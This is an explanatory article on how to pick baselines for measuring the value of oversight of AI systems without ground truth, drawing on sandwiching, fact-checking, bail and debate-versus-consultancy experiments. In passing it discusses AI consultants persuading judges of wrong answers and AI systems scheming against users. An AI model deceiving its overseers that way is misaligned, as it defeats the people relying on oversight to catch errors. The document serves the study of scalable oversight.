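# Choosing baselines to measure the value of oversight when ground truth is unavailable

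## What the value of oversight means, and what is lost without correct answers

Oversight of an AI system means that a person or another AI system, called the overseer, reviews the system's output and can correct or reject it. For example, a programmer reads an AI agent's code before merging it, and a judge sees an algorithm's risk score before deciding on bail. Oversight takes time and money, and overseers make mistakes, including overruling a system that was right, so anyone who pays for it has reason to ask how much it improves the results.

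The value of oversight is the score of the decisions made with the overseer minus the score under a baseline. The baseline is the arrangement that stands in for having no such overseer, such as accepting the system's output unchecked. Both scores depend on a reference, which is whatever counts as correct. The best reference is ground truth, the correct answer that the evaluator knows independently of everyone under evaluation.

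People often confuse the baseline with the reference, partly because one person can fill either role. Suppose a company has junior engineers check AI-written code and also employs one very good senior engineer. If the senior is the baseline, the company learns whether the juniors' checking gives better results than the senior's. It could instead use the senior's verdicts as the reference and learn whether the juniors' checking brings decisions closer to what the senior would have said. If the senior fills both roles, the baseline scores perfectly by construction, so no junior can show a positive value.

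These choices matter a great deal in scalable oversight, the study of methods that might let weaker judges supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists two common themes, giving the weaker overseer more computing power and having capable systems debate each other in front of it, but adds that these might not scale to superhuman systems. The work is still mostly experimental, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a frontier lab using such protocols in production. Scalable oversight also faces what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls a dependency trap, in which people want AI help most where expert judgment is unreliable or scarce, yet need human judgment to be confident that the help is good.

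Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, got around the circle with a design called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is better than ordinary people and worse than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts come in only at the end, as the reference. In the experiment itself the answer keys of two existing tests took the experts' place. One test was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and the other was QuALITY, which has questions about stories of some 5,000 words that participants had five minutes to deal with. People chatting with the model got 75.4% right on MMLU and 76.8% on QuALITY. How much their involvement was worth depends on the row one reads:

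| Baseline | MMLU accuracy | Value of oversight | QuALITY accuracy | Value of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants without the model | 57.2% | +18.2 points | 48.6% | +28.2 points |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | +18.2 points | 59.2% | +17.6 points |
| Model, best of 20 reasoned attempts | 65.6% | +9.8 points | 66.9% | +9.9 points |

Every row uses the same reference but a different baseline, and on QuALITY the value of oversight falls by almost two thirds from the top row to the bottom. Even the top row's baseline depends on a choice about which participants to include. Bowman and colleagues left out one participant per test who did far better unaided than the rest (84% on MMLU), because the design requires people who know less than the model. Including that person would have raised the unaided MMLU baseline to about 63%.

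The value of oversight may also be negative. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with deploying AI agents in companies, cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which humans and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The better of the two is a demanding baseline, but a natural one for someone deciding whether to keep the human.

### Four ways for the answer to be missing

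Without the answer keys, nobody could fill in any cell of that table. Answer keys are missing for different reasons, and the reason determines what an evaluator can do.

Some answers are not known yet. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give the example of whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, will go up next week. An evaluator who can wait a week will have the correct answer. Waiting doesn't work when the forecast is about the next decade and the decision about the overseer is due this month.

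Other answers already exist but cost too much to establish for every item. A change to a large program either introduces a bug or doesn't, but a reviewer might need days to be sure. *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), a benchmark for AI code reviewers, therefore uses defects that somebody has already found, each paired with the patch that fixed it. The strongest agent caught only about a third of them. This kind of answer key is reliable for the defects it lists, but it leaves out bugs that everyone has missed, so a reviewer who finds one gets no credit. Most benchmarks in this area use the comments that human reviewers left, which *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) criticises as noisy and incomplete. An evaluator with enough money can pay for a thorough investigation of a random sample and score the overseer on that.

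Expert judgment is a much less useful reference when experts dispute the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals, then estimated how often one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's. Before any discussion, they agreed 53% of the time, compared with about 50% by chance. Letting researchers talk in pairs and keeping only their strongly confident preferences raised agreement to 68%. Keeping only pairs of proposals with clearly different scores, and limiting how often any proposal could appear, raised it to 77% on the 92 pairs that became the benchmark. Some disagreements came from simple mistakes, such as misreading a proposal, which discussion can fix. Others were about whether a technique would work at all. Filtering produces a usable reference, but it keeps the pairs that researchers find easier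 to agree on, and an overseer may be most needed on the pairs it removes.

Agreement does not make an answer correct either. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) discusses tasks that have no clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Its historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. A panel of physicists in 1880 would have largely agreed that the aether existed, and an answer key based on their judgments would have been wrong.

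Finally, some answers never become observable, because they concern what would have happened after a different decision. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) studied bail hearings in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrestee without a deposit or imposes cash bail. If the judge imposes cash bail, nobody can observe whether the arrestee would have returned to court if released without it. The decisions being evaluated determine which outcomes can be observed, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes the same problem in child welfare, where some outcomes appear only for the cases that officials chose to investigate. Neither waiting nor spending more on checking old cases would reveal the missing outcomes.

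### Scoring a probability

Overseers are often unsure, so it is useful to score their probabilities directly. Forecasters have two standard ways to do this, the Brier loss and the log score. The Brier loss is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 has a loss of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to what turned out true, and higher is better. The same forecast scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it doesn't.

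The Brier score and the log score differ most in how heavily they penalize confident mistakes. If someone assigns a probability of 0.99 to an event that does not happen, the Brier loss is 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. The log score is −4.6, and it falls without limit as the stated probability approaches 1.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) gives the absolute gap between forecast and outcome as an example of an improper rule. If an overseer believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected gap of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while reporting 1 gives only 0.3, so the overseer does better by exaggerating. Under the Brier loss, the honest report has an expected loss of 0.21 and the exaggerated one 0.30.

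### Why the sign stays hidden

Now let an AI system give an event the probability p, let the overseer change it to q, and let the event's true probability be t. (For a question with a settled answer, such as whether a file contains a particular bug, t is just 0 or 1.) The outcome is 1 with probability t, so the system's expected Brier loss is

t(1 − p)² + (1 − t)p² = (p − t)² + t(1 − t).

The first term on the right is the squared distance between the forecast and the truth. The second is the unpredictability of the event itself, which no forecaster can remove. The overseer's expected loss has the same form with q in place of p. Subtract it from the system's loss and the unpredictability cancels, leaving the expected gain from oversight:

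(p − t)² − (q − t)² = (p − q)(p + q − 2t).

Suppose the system says 0.7 and the overseer lowers it to 0.5. If t is 0.4, the gain is 0.2 × 0.4 = +0.08. If t is 0.8, it is 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08. The evaluator sees the same two forecasts in both cases, even though the overseer helps in the first and hurts in the second. Oversight helps here if t is below 0.6, the midpoint between the two forecasts, and hurts if t is above it. In general, it helps only when t is on the overseer's side of the midpoint. Switching to the log score doesn't remove the problem, because its threshold for this pair of forecasts is nearly the same, about 0.603.

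Subtracting a baseline still removes the unpredictability term without anyone having to estimate it. At t = 0.4 that term is 0.24, three times the gain. The remaining difference is linear in t. *Evaluating probability forecasts* (Lai, Gross and Shen, 2011) shows that this linearity holds for a broad class of loss functions, and that it lets an evaluator substitute the observed outcome for the unknown probability and be right on average. In the example, the observed gain is −0.16 if the event happens and +0.24 if it doesn't, so a single item is very noisy. Over a hundred independent items like it, the standard error of the average gain falls to about 0.02, small enough to tell +0.08 from −0.08.

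All of that depends on having outcomes. Without them, the evaluator knows only that the expected gain lies between −0.16 and +0.24. Substituting either of the two available forecasts for t determines the sign of the gain by assumption. If the evaluator uses the overseer's forecast q, the gain becomes (p − q)², here +0.04, which is positive whenever the overseer changes anything. If the evaluator uses the system's forecast p, the gain becomes −(p − q)², here −0.04, so every correction appears harmful.

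Some information about the truth has to come from outside the pair, such as a more careful judge's verdict or agreement among several forecasters or models. This information can be surprisingly incomplete, as the bail study shows. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the judge an algorithm's recommendation in a random selection of hearings and withheld it in the others. The judge can make two kinds of mistake: releasing someone who then offends, and imposing cash bail on someone who would not have offended. The evaluator can't observe the second kind, but can still compare the total number of mistakes in the two groups. In a hypothetical example, each group has 100 hearings, and N is the number of people per hundred who would not offend if released. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 70 people, of whom 14 offend and 56 do not, so the total is 14 + (N − 56) = N − 42 mistakes. With it,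 the judge releases 60, of whom 8 offend and 52 do not, so the total is 8 + (N − 52) = N − 44. N is unknown, but random assignment makes it the same in both groups apart from chance, so it cancels when one total is subtracted from the other. The recommendation therefore prevents two mistakes per hundred hearings in this example, even though the error rate is unknown both with and without it.

This cancellation does reveal the sign, because real outcomes are available in both groups for the people the judge released. In the trial, the judge agreed with the algorithm about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing its recommendation, and the rate of mistakes did not change. Comparing the judge with the algorithm acting alone was harder, because the algorithm never decided a case alone. When it would have released someone on whom the judge imposed cash bail, the relevant outcome is missing.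 Ben-Michael and colleagues could therefore derive only upper and lower bounds for that comparison, but the bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

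## Choosing what to compare the overseer with

The right baseline depends on the decision the comparison will inform. A company considering dropping code review should compare its reviewers with accepting everything, because without review it would merge the AI's code unread. A hospital whose doctors must sign every diagnosis can only decide whether to give them an AI assistant, so it should compare assisted doctors with doctors working alone. The company and the hospital could rightly reach opposite verdicts from identical experimental results.

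### Chance

The lowest baseline is the score from random guessing. Beating it shows that the overseer's answers carry some information, which is worth establishing in a pilot, but random guessing is almost never the real alternative to using the overseer. This baseline is also easy to set too low. A guesser is right half the time on a question with two possible answers, but if 95 of every 100 code changes are fine, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it is right 95% of the time. When one answer is much more common than the others, the baseline should be the score from always giving that answer.

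### The AI alone or the human alone

The deference baseline is the score from accepting the AI system's answer every time. It suits anyone deciding whether to keep an overseer. The unaided baseline is the overseer's score without the AI system. It suits anyone deciding whether to give AI help to a person who will make the decision anyway.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation bias*, ran an experiment in which the verdict on oversight depends on the choice of baseline. In their Study 1, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language that very few people know. Participants recorded their own guess, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 about the problem, then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model,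 asked directly, was right on exactly three of each person's four.

Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after consulting the model. If they had deferred to the model on every answer, they would have scored 75%, a gain of 20 points over the unaided baseline without overseeing anything. Their actual score was 16 points better than the unaided baseline and 4 points worse than deference, and both differences are statistically significant. The unaided baseline is too easy to beat whenever the AI is more accurate than the overseer, because the overseer gets credit for the AI's knowledge.

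*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) separates copying from a real contribution by splitting the problems into those the AI solves alone and those it doesn't. Copying helps only on the problems that the AI solves. In Study 1, the model got one of each participant's questions wrong, or 192 in total, and participants answered 72 of these correctly. But they also rejected the model's answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions where it was right, so they got about 30 fewer of the 768 questions right than if they had always deferred, which is the 4-point gap. On a two-choice question, every rejection either fixes an error or creates one, so an overseer beats deference only if more than half of the rejections are right, and here about 40% were.

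Participants contributed little even to some of the 72 successes. In 20 of them, the model argued for the correct answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it beforehand. In 40, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or did both.

Without an answer key, an evaluator couldn't sort these rejections into good and bad, but could still count them. Participants departed from the model's answer on about 175 of the 768 questions, or 23%, so the value of oversight compared with deference must be between −23 and +23 points. That range is too wide to be much use here, but an overseer who changes only 1% of answers can't be improving accuracy by more than one point.

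Recchia and his colleagues also tested two protocols. Half of the participants saw the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation, and the other half went straight to the conversation. The group that saw both arguments scored 73% and the other group 69%. Both scores are well above 55% and below 75%, but only the 69% is significantly below 75%. In the planned test, the protocols did not differ significantly in how much they improved accuracy. In an unplanned analysis, the people who had seen both arguments did better on the questions where the model was wrong, which is where an overseer is most needed. This advantage may be real, but a new experiment would have to be designed to test it. The group that saw no arguments had the better Brier loss, apparently because it trusted the model more and the model was usually right.

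Deference can also be too easy to beat if the experimenters get less out of the model than they could. Better prompting alone raised the score of Bowman and colleagues' model on MMLU exam questions by about 8 points. An evaluator who only asks the model directly would credit those points to the overseer. More than half of the gain came from first showing the model five solved examples, though, which someone with no answer key at all might not have. Some debate experiments use an even weaker baseline, a form of consultancy in which the AI must argue for the wrong answer half the time, so deferring to it is no better than guessing.

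### What the unaided overseer is allowed to do

In Study 1 the unaided score came from a quick guess before the conversation. A person without AI would normally use the time the conversation took to do something else, such as look up the answer. Study 2 in *Confirmation bias* shows how much this can matter. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 per question to answer 48 questions each. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received AI-written guidelines suggesting what to look up.

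The group with guidelines scored 73% and the group without scored 74%. Neither did better than accepting GPT-4's answers without checking them. In the first wave of participants, the guidelines group did significantly worse, by about two points. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for each correct answer and told people they could spend longer. Experts who examined the guidelines thought only about 40% of the guidelines would be useful to a non-expert. Researching the questions also made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong.

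The researchers had another ten people do the same web research without seeing any AI answer, and they also scored 73%. In both studies, people's first guesses were only slightly better than a coin flip. Seeing GPT-4's answer and then researching it appears to add more than 20 points compared with those guesses, but GPT-4's answer added about one point or nothing compared with people who had the same time and search engine. The group of ten was small and not randomly assigned, and individual scores ran from 50% to 90%, so its average could easily be off by 8 points in either direction. Even so, the group's result is much closer to what a working professional would do without AI than the first guesses are.

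### Gains from what people already know

With the model's help, participants in Bowman and colleagues' experiment were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than the model alone. Participants in Study 1 did not beat both baselines. *Confirmation bias* suggests that Bowman's participants may have answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest, which would raise accuracy without anyone judging whether the model's arguments were sound.

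In the original conversations on MMLU, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and those who ended with the wrong one had sent 5.6. In a second dataset from the same team the gap was wider, 3.6 against 5.8. One might expect the opposite if questioning the model at length exposed its mistakes. But hard questions tend to produce both long conversations and wrong answers, whatever strategy people use, so message counts can't show whether long questioning helps. On QuALITY, the test about long stories, the number of messages had no relation to accuracy.

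A rough calculation gives the explanation more support. Suppose that each participant either knew the answer to an MMLU question or guessed among the four choices. To score 57.2% unaided, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they give those answers and copy the model on the remaining 57%, where it is right 57.2% of the time, they score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%.

The actual score was 75.4%. The calculation assumes that people can tell what they know from what they are guessing, and that the model does equally well on the questions they don't know, so the close match is partly luck. Still, participants could have gained that much without evaluating the model's reasoning. On QuALITY, the same calculation predicts 72%, and participants scored 76.8%. They probably did something more useful there, since several reported checking the model's answers by asking it for quotations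 and then finding them in the story.

Answering what you know and copying the rest from the model works only while you know things that the model doesn't. Study 1 deliberately used topics where people knew very little. An unaided score of 55% on two-choice questions corresponds to knowing 10% of the answers, so the calculation predicts 77.5% for this rule, barely above deference. The participants did worse than that, scoring 71%. As models come to know more of what people know, gains like the one on MMLU should shrink too, so an experiment from 2022 is weak evidence of whether the same people could usefully oversee a current model.

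### The better of the two alone

Someone who is free to drop either the human or the AI should compare the pair with whichever does better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that human-AI teams fell short of this standard on average. It expressed each of 370 comparisons as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On this scale, teams averaged 0.64 above humans alone but 0.23 below the better of the two alone. They averaged 0.30 above the AI alone, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

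On average, the teams could do worse than the better party without doing worse than the AI, because the better party was sometimes the human. In the 249 comparisons where the AI alone was better, the teams did worse than the AI by 0.54. In the other 121, where the human alone was better, the teams did better than the human by 0.46. Two tasks from one of the experiments show this pattern clearly because they had the same design, participant pool and AI accuracy. The table shows them next to the Study 1 results.

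| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together | Value against unaided | Value against deference | Value against the better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |
| Law, medicine and Lojban (Study 1) | 55% | 75% | 71% | +16 | −4 | −4 |

The unaided baseline ranks the tasks in the wrong order for anyone deciding where to keep human overseers. It makes overseers look more useful on hotel reviews than on birds, although they made the AI's hotel results worse and its bird results much better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI on it. If so, overseers contribute least on tasks where the AI outperforms them most.

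Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers, with small checks by the researchers. Human–AI teams did better than humans alone (+0.53) but worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.35). The first figure rests on 1,955 comparisons and the second on only 171, because the other experiments never measured the AI alone. More than nine in ten of the comparisons therefore can't be used to judge whether the human was worth keeping. Selective publication may also inflate the advantage over humans alone. The 2024 analysis found signs that studies showing this advantage were more likely to be published, but no such signs for comparisons with the better of the two.

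To use the better-party baseline, the evaluator has to know which party is better, and that is often unclear without ground truth. Even with an answer key, choosing the higher of two noisy scores sets the baseline slightly too high. Suppose the human and the AI are equally accurate, and the experiment measures each with a standard error of 3 points. The higher score will on average be about 1.7 points above the true accuracy, so a team that is just as accurate will appear about 1.7 points worse than the baseline. This bias may explain a little of the meta-analysis's negative result, mainly in experiments where the two parties were similarly accurate.

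The baseline can also be too easy to beat. If the human and the AI make different mistakes, a simple rule for dividing the work between them may beat either one alone, and an elaborate oversight procedure ought to beat that rule too.

### Giving the overseer only part of the work

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested such a rule at Google DeepMind. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. The answer key was the majority vote of three trained raters, so it contains errors. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right on 87.7% of the sentences. People recruited online, working without AI, were right on 80.6% when several of them voted on each sentence. (An appendix gives 84.7% for the same vote, which is still below the AI.) Measured against the deference baseline, having people instead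 of the AI rate every sentence lowers accuracy by 7.1 points.

The researchers then gave people only the sentences on which the AI fact-checker was unsure. To measure its confidence, they ran it 50 times on each sentence and calculated the share of valid runs that agreed with the majority. That share was 0.62 or less for 280 sentences. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human vote was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human vote for those sentences and the AI for the rest gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

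People were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on the 280 sentences, which comes to about 30 extra correct answers. Across all 1,918 sentences, those 30 answers raise accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. On the other 1,638 sentences, the AI was right about 92% of the time and people about 82%, so using the human vote there would have lost about 166 correct answers, or 8.7 points. Having people rate everything therefore lowers accuracy by 7.1 points overall (8.7 − 1.6). The same people improved accuracy when they rated only the 280 sentences, which took about 15% as many human ratings.

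An evaluator who looked only at the 280 sentences would put the value of oversight at 10.8 points, since deference scores 60.5% on them. That figure is correct for those sentences but nearly seven times too high for the whole workload. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, which probably inflates the 1.6 points somewhat. A range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone, so the gain doesn't depend on that exact cut-off.

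### How practice changed the benefit of assistance

The researchers next showed people parts of the fact-checker's work on the 280 difficult sentences. Individual accuracy was 67.3% without help and 73.3% in a separate group that saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its conclusions. This evidence improved accuracy when the AI's verdict was right and did not reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict as well made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the net improvement was not significant.

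In a further round, several people with evidence voted on each sentence, and they were right on 84.5% of the 280. That was 24 points above the AI, or about 67 sentences, and it raised the overall figure to 91.3%. The evidence seems to add 2 points to the 89.3% from unassisted voters, though some of that gain may come from practice, because the 89.3% came from the first round and anyone from the earlier rounds could take part in the later one.

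The results of the next round make that more likely. By then, the accuracy of unassisted individuals had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. On the 280 difficult ones they scored 74.1%, slightly more than the earlier group had scored with evidence. Evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing people everything, including the AI's verdict and its confidence, lowered their accuracy to 70.0%. With people voting on the difficult sentences and the AI handling the rest, overall accuracy was 90.3% without assistance and 90.5% with evidence, so the benefit of assistance had fallen from 2 points to 0.2. An unaided baseline measured on beginners becomes too easy to beat once the overseers have practised, so an evaluator should measure it again at the same time as the procedure under test, with equally experienced people.

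### The same budget spent differently

Even if oversight beats either party working alone, it may be a poor use of money if something cheaper would have done as well. The baseline for deciding whether to pay for oversight is the best alternative the same budget could buy, such as several cheap reviewers voting or more attempts by the model.

Voting alone can make a large difference. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, combining the separate answers of four unaided people, weighted by confidence, gave a score of 66.0% on MMLU, compared with 57.2% for the average individual. This matched the model's best score. When people could consult the model, the same kind of vote reached 78.0%, so the model added 12 points for a team of four, compared with 18 for one person. On QuALITY, voting raised the unaided score only from 48.6% to 50.0%, because people who hadn't had time to read the story gained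 little from combining their guesses.

A fair comparison gives each option the same resources. Jain and his colleagues matched the number of votes per sentence, but people took longer over each sentence with every kind of assistance. With equal hours, the unassisted group could have cast more votes, and the apparent benefit of assistance would probably have been smaller. A fair comparison also requires a serious attempt to make the cheaper option work. An AI monitor will be too easy to beat if a team spends an afternoon prompting it and months refining its own oversight procedure.

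### When someone else is already checking

Organisations often have several checks in place, and the value of each one depends on the others. In an invented example, an AI system writes 1,000 code changes containing 100 errors. A human reviewer catches 60 of the errors, an AI monitor also catches 60, and together they catch 70, so both catch the same 50 and each catches 10 that the other misses. The human reviewer therefore adds 60 caught errors if there is no other check, but only 10 if the monitor is already running.

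*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls the second kind of quantity a marginal value. For an AI system A joining a human H, it is

v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

where v is the value of the decisions that each party, or both together, can make. In the example this is 70 − 60 = 10, and swapping A and H gives the same result for the human. The marginal value can also be larger than what a checker achieves alone. If a monitor alone catches 20 errors and a human alone 10, but the monitor's warnings tell the human where to look and together they catch 50, then the human adds 30 by joining the monitor and only 10 by working alone.

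The Shapley value averages a checker's contribution over every order in which the checkers could have joined. In the original example, the human adds 60 when first and 10 when second, so the human's Shapley value is 35. The monitor's is also 35, and the two add up to the 70 errors caught. The other figures don't add up to 70, since 60 + 60 is 120 and 10 + 10 is 20. With three checkers, there are six orders to average over and the evaluator needs a score for each of the seven possible combinations, so the work grows quickly as checkers are added.

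When the monitor is already running and the decision is whether to keep human review, the right figure is the 10 extra errors the human catches. If human review costs $10 per change, it costs $10,000 in total, or $1,000 per extra error caught. When the system has no checks and the decision is whether to add human review, the right figure is 60 errors, at about $167 each. The figure of 35 is useful for dividing credit or a bonus pool between the monitoring and code review teams, but it is misleading for decisions about cuts, because removing the human reviewer would let through only 10 more errors.

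An overseer's marginal value can fall even if the overseer doesn't change. Suppose a monitor is upgraded and catches 65 errors instead of 60, but the human was already catching the extra five. The two together still catch 70, so the human now adds only 5 instead of 10. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* makes the corresponding point about AI systems, which may get better at working alone by gaining information that the human already has. The experiments in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* fit this. GPT-4o did far better than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B when each worked alone, but most of that lead disappeared when each worked with a person. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore proposes evaluating people and AI by the information each has that the other's decisions don't already use.

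An investigator can get the figures of 60, 60 and 70 without a complete answer key, because they count only errors that somebody caught, and each of those can be confirmed individually. The 30 errors that both checkers missed don't affect the differences between these figures, so the investigator doesn't need to know about them. The investigator should also count false alarms, because a count of catches alone overstates the value of a reviewer who blocks good changes.

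The human and the monitor have to check the same changes separately. If the reviewer has already seen the monitor's warnings, nobody can tell which errors the reviewer would have found without them. The total of 70 may also drop once they work together. Jain and his colleagues found that people who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. A reviewer who sees the monitor pass a change may likewise stop looking and miss some of the 10 errors that only the reviewer would have caught.

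## Baselines in debate experiments

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this method in 2018. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that AI systems trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth. In a typical experiment, each question has two answers, one of them correct, and each debater defends one. The debaters exchange arguments for a few rounds, and the judge picks an answer or gives each one a probability.

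The researchers know the correct answer, so they can count how often the judge picks it. To measure how much the debate contributed, they also have to decide what the judge would have had instead of the debate. Researchers have used at least six such baselines in papers on debate.

### What the judge gets under each procedure

The simplest alternative is the unaided baseline, in which the judge answers alone. Many papers call this direct question answering. In many experiments the questions are about a story that only the debaters can read, so a judge working alone can do little more than guess. Some researchers also test a judge who has read the whole story, which shows how well the judge could do with all the evidence.

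In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer without an opponent, and the judge can usually ask it questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced this baseline in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* and picked the consultant's side at random, so it defended the wrong answer half the time. They wanted the baseline to represent a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training AI systems on people's ratings. If raters can't tell true answers from false ones, that training teaches a system to sound right whether or not it is.

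In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people normally use AI. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and people don't normally make the model defend an answer it would not have given. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that letting the AI choose can work even if the AI is scheming against its users, as long as developers train it to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible.

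In double consultancy, the judge hears a separate case for each answer, as in debate, but the consultants don't reply to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training debaters to win made judges more accurate, but training consultants to persuade did not. *Confirmation bias* reports that double consultancy was the strongest of its baselines.

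Finally, researchers can use the prior baseline, the answer that the judge gives before hearing any arguments. It takes little effort to collect, and because the same judge answers before and after the debate, differences in ability between judges cancel out.

| Baseline | What the judge has | What debate adds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | The question and both answers | Arguments for both answers, with any evidence they quote |
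| Judge alone with the source text | The same, plus all the evidence | Arguments, but the judge loses most of the text |
| Random consultancy | A case for one answer, wrong half the time | A case for the other answer, and replies |
| Open consultancy | A case for the answer the AI prefers | An opponent |
| Double consultancy | A separate case for each answer | Replies |
| Judge's prior | The question and both answers, on a first look | Arguments, and a second look at the question |

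As the right-hand column shows, the meaning of "debate improved accuracy by 10 points" depends heavily on the baseline. If the judge has not read the story, much of the gain over answering alone may come from the debaters' quotations, and a search tool that found the same passages might help as much. Double consultancy comes closest to isolating the effect of the exchange between the debaters.

The amount the judge reads also matters. Michael and colleagues let a consultant write twice as much per round as a single debater, so that the judge could read as much in consultancy as in debate. Without this adjustment, three rounds would give the judge six speeches in debate but only three of the same length in consultancy.

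### Debate against random consultancy

The experts in the main experiment by Michael and colleagues were 19 people at New York University, 12 of them from its debating team. They argued about short science fiction stories that the judges had not read. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy (p = 0.04). In 91% of debates, the judge's first probability was between 45% and 55%, so judges working alone would have scored about 50%.

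Debate outperformed consultancy even though its judges saw less of the story. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average and revealed 3.5% of the story, while consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds and revealed 5.8%. Consultancy judges had no one with a reason to quote the passages the consultant left out. In about half of their mistakes, they failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer.

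One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers added consultancy four months into data collection, after the set of debaters had changed. Debate's advantage also disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the experts. Judges were then right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 argued for wrong answers so unconvincingly that judges did better when it defended the wrong answer (87%) than the right one (74%). A consultancy baseline therefore depends on how well the consultant deceives, and a model trained to be honest may poorly represent a deceptive one.

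Accuracy also doesn't show how confident judges were when they were wrong. The researchers scored judges with a base-2 log score, minus 0.05 each time the judge asked for another round. A judge who answers 50% and stops immediately scores −1. The average was −0.89 for debates between people and −1.24 for consultancies, so the consultancy judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% immediately, although they were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains at most about 0.2 of the difference, and the rest comes from judges who were confident and wrong.

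In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Judges who could not see the story were more accurate after debate than after random consultancy or when they answered alone. Human judges were more accurate than language model judges.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI systems as both debaters and judges. Debate beat random consultancy on all of them. Compared with the judge alone, debate's results depended on whether the debaters had information that the judge lacked. When only the debaters could read the source text, debate beat the judge alone, except with the weakest judge. But every judge did best when it read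 the text itself.

When the judge and the debaters could see the same material, debate helped much less. On text questions of this kind, GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with debate than alone, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate, as did Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging debates between copies of itself. Kenton and colleagues concluded that random consultancy is probably a weak baseline, and that a clear win over the judge alone would be strong evidence for debate.

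### What changes when the AI chooses its side

The advantage over consultancy depends heavily on the coin flip that assigns the consultant's side, as a calculation from Michael and colleagues' results shows. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. If half of all sessions were of that kind, the overall 74% implies that judges were right about 88% of the time when the consultant defended the correct answer. If a consultant defends the correct answer a share h of the time, the judge's accuracy is therefore

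0.60 + 0.28h.

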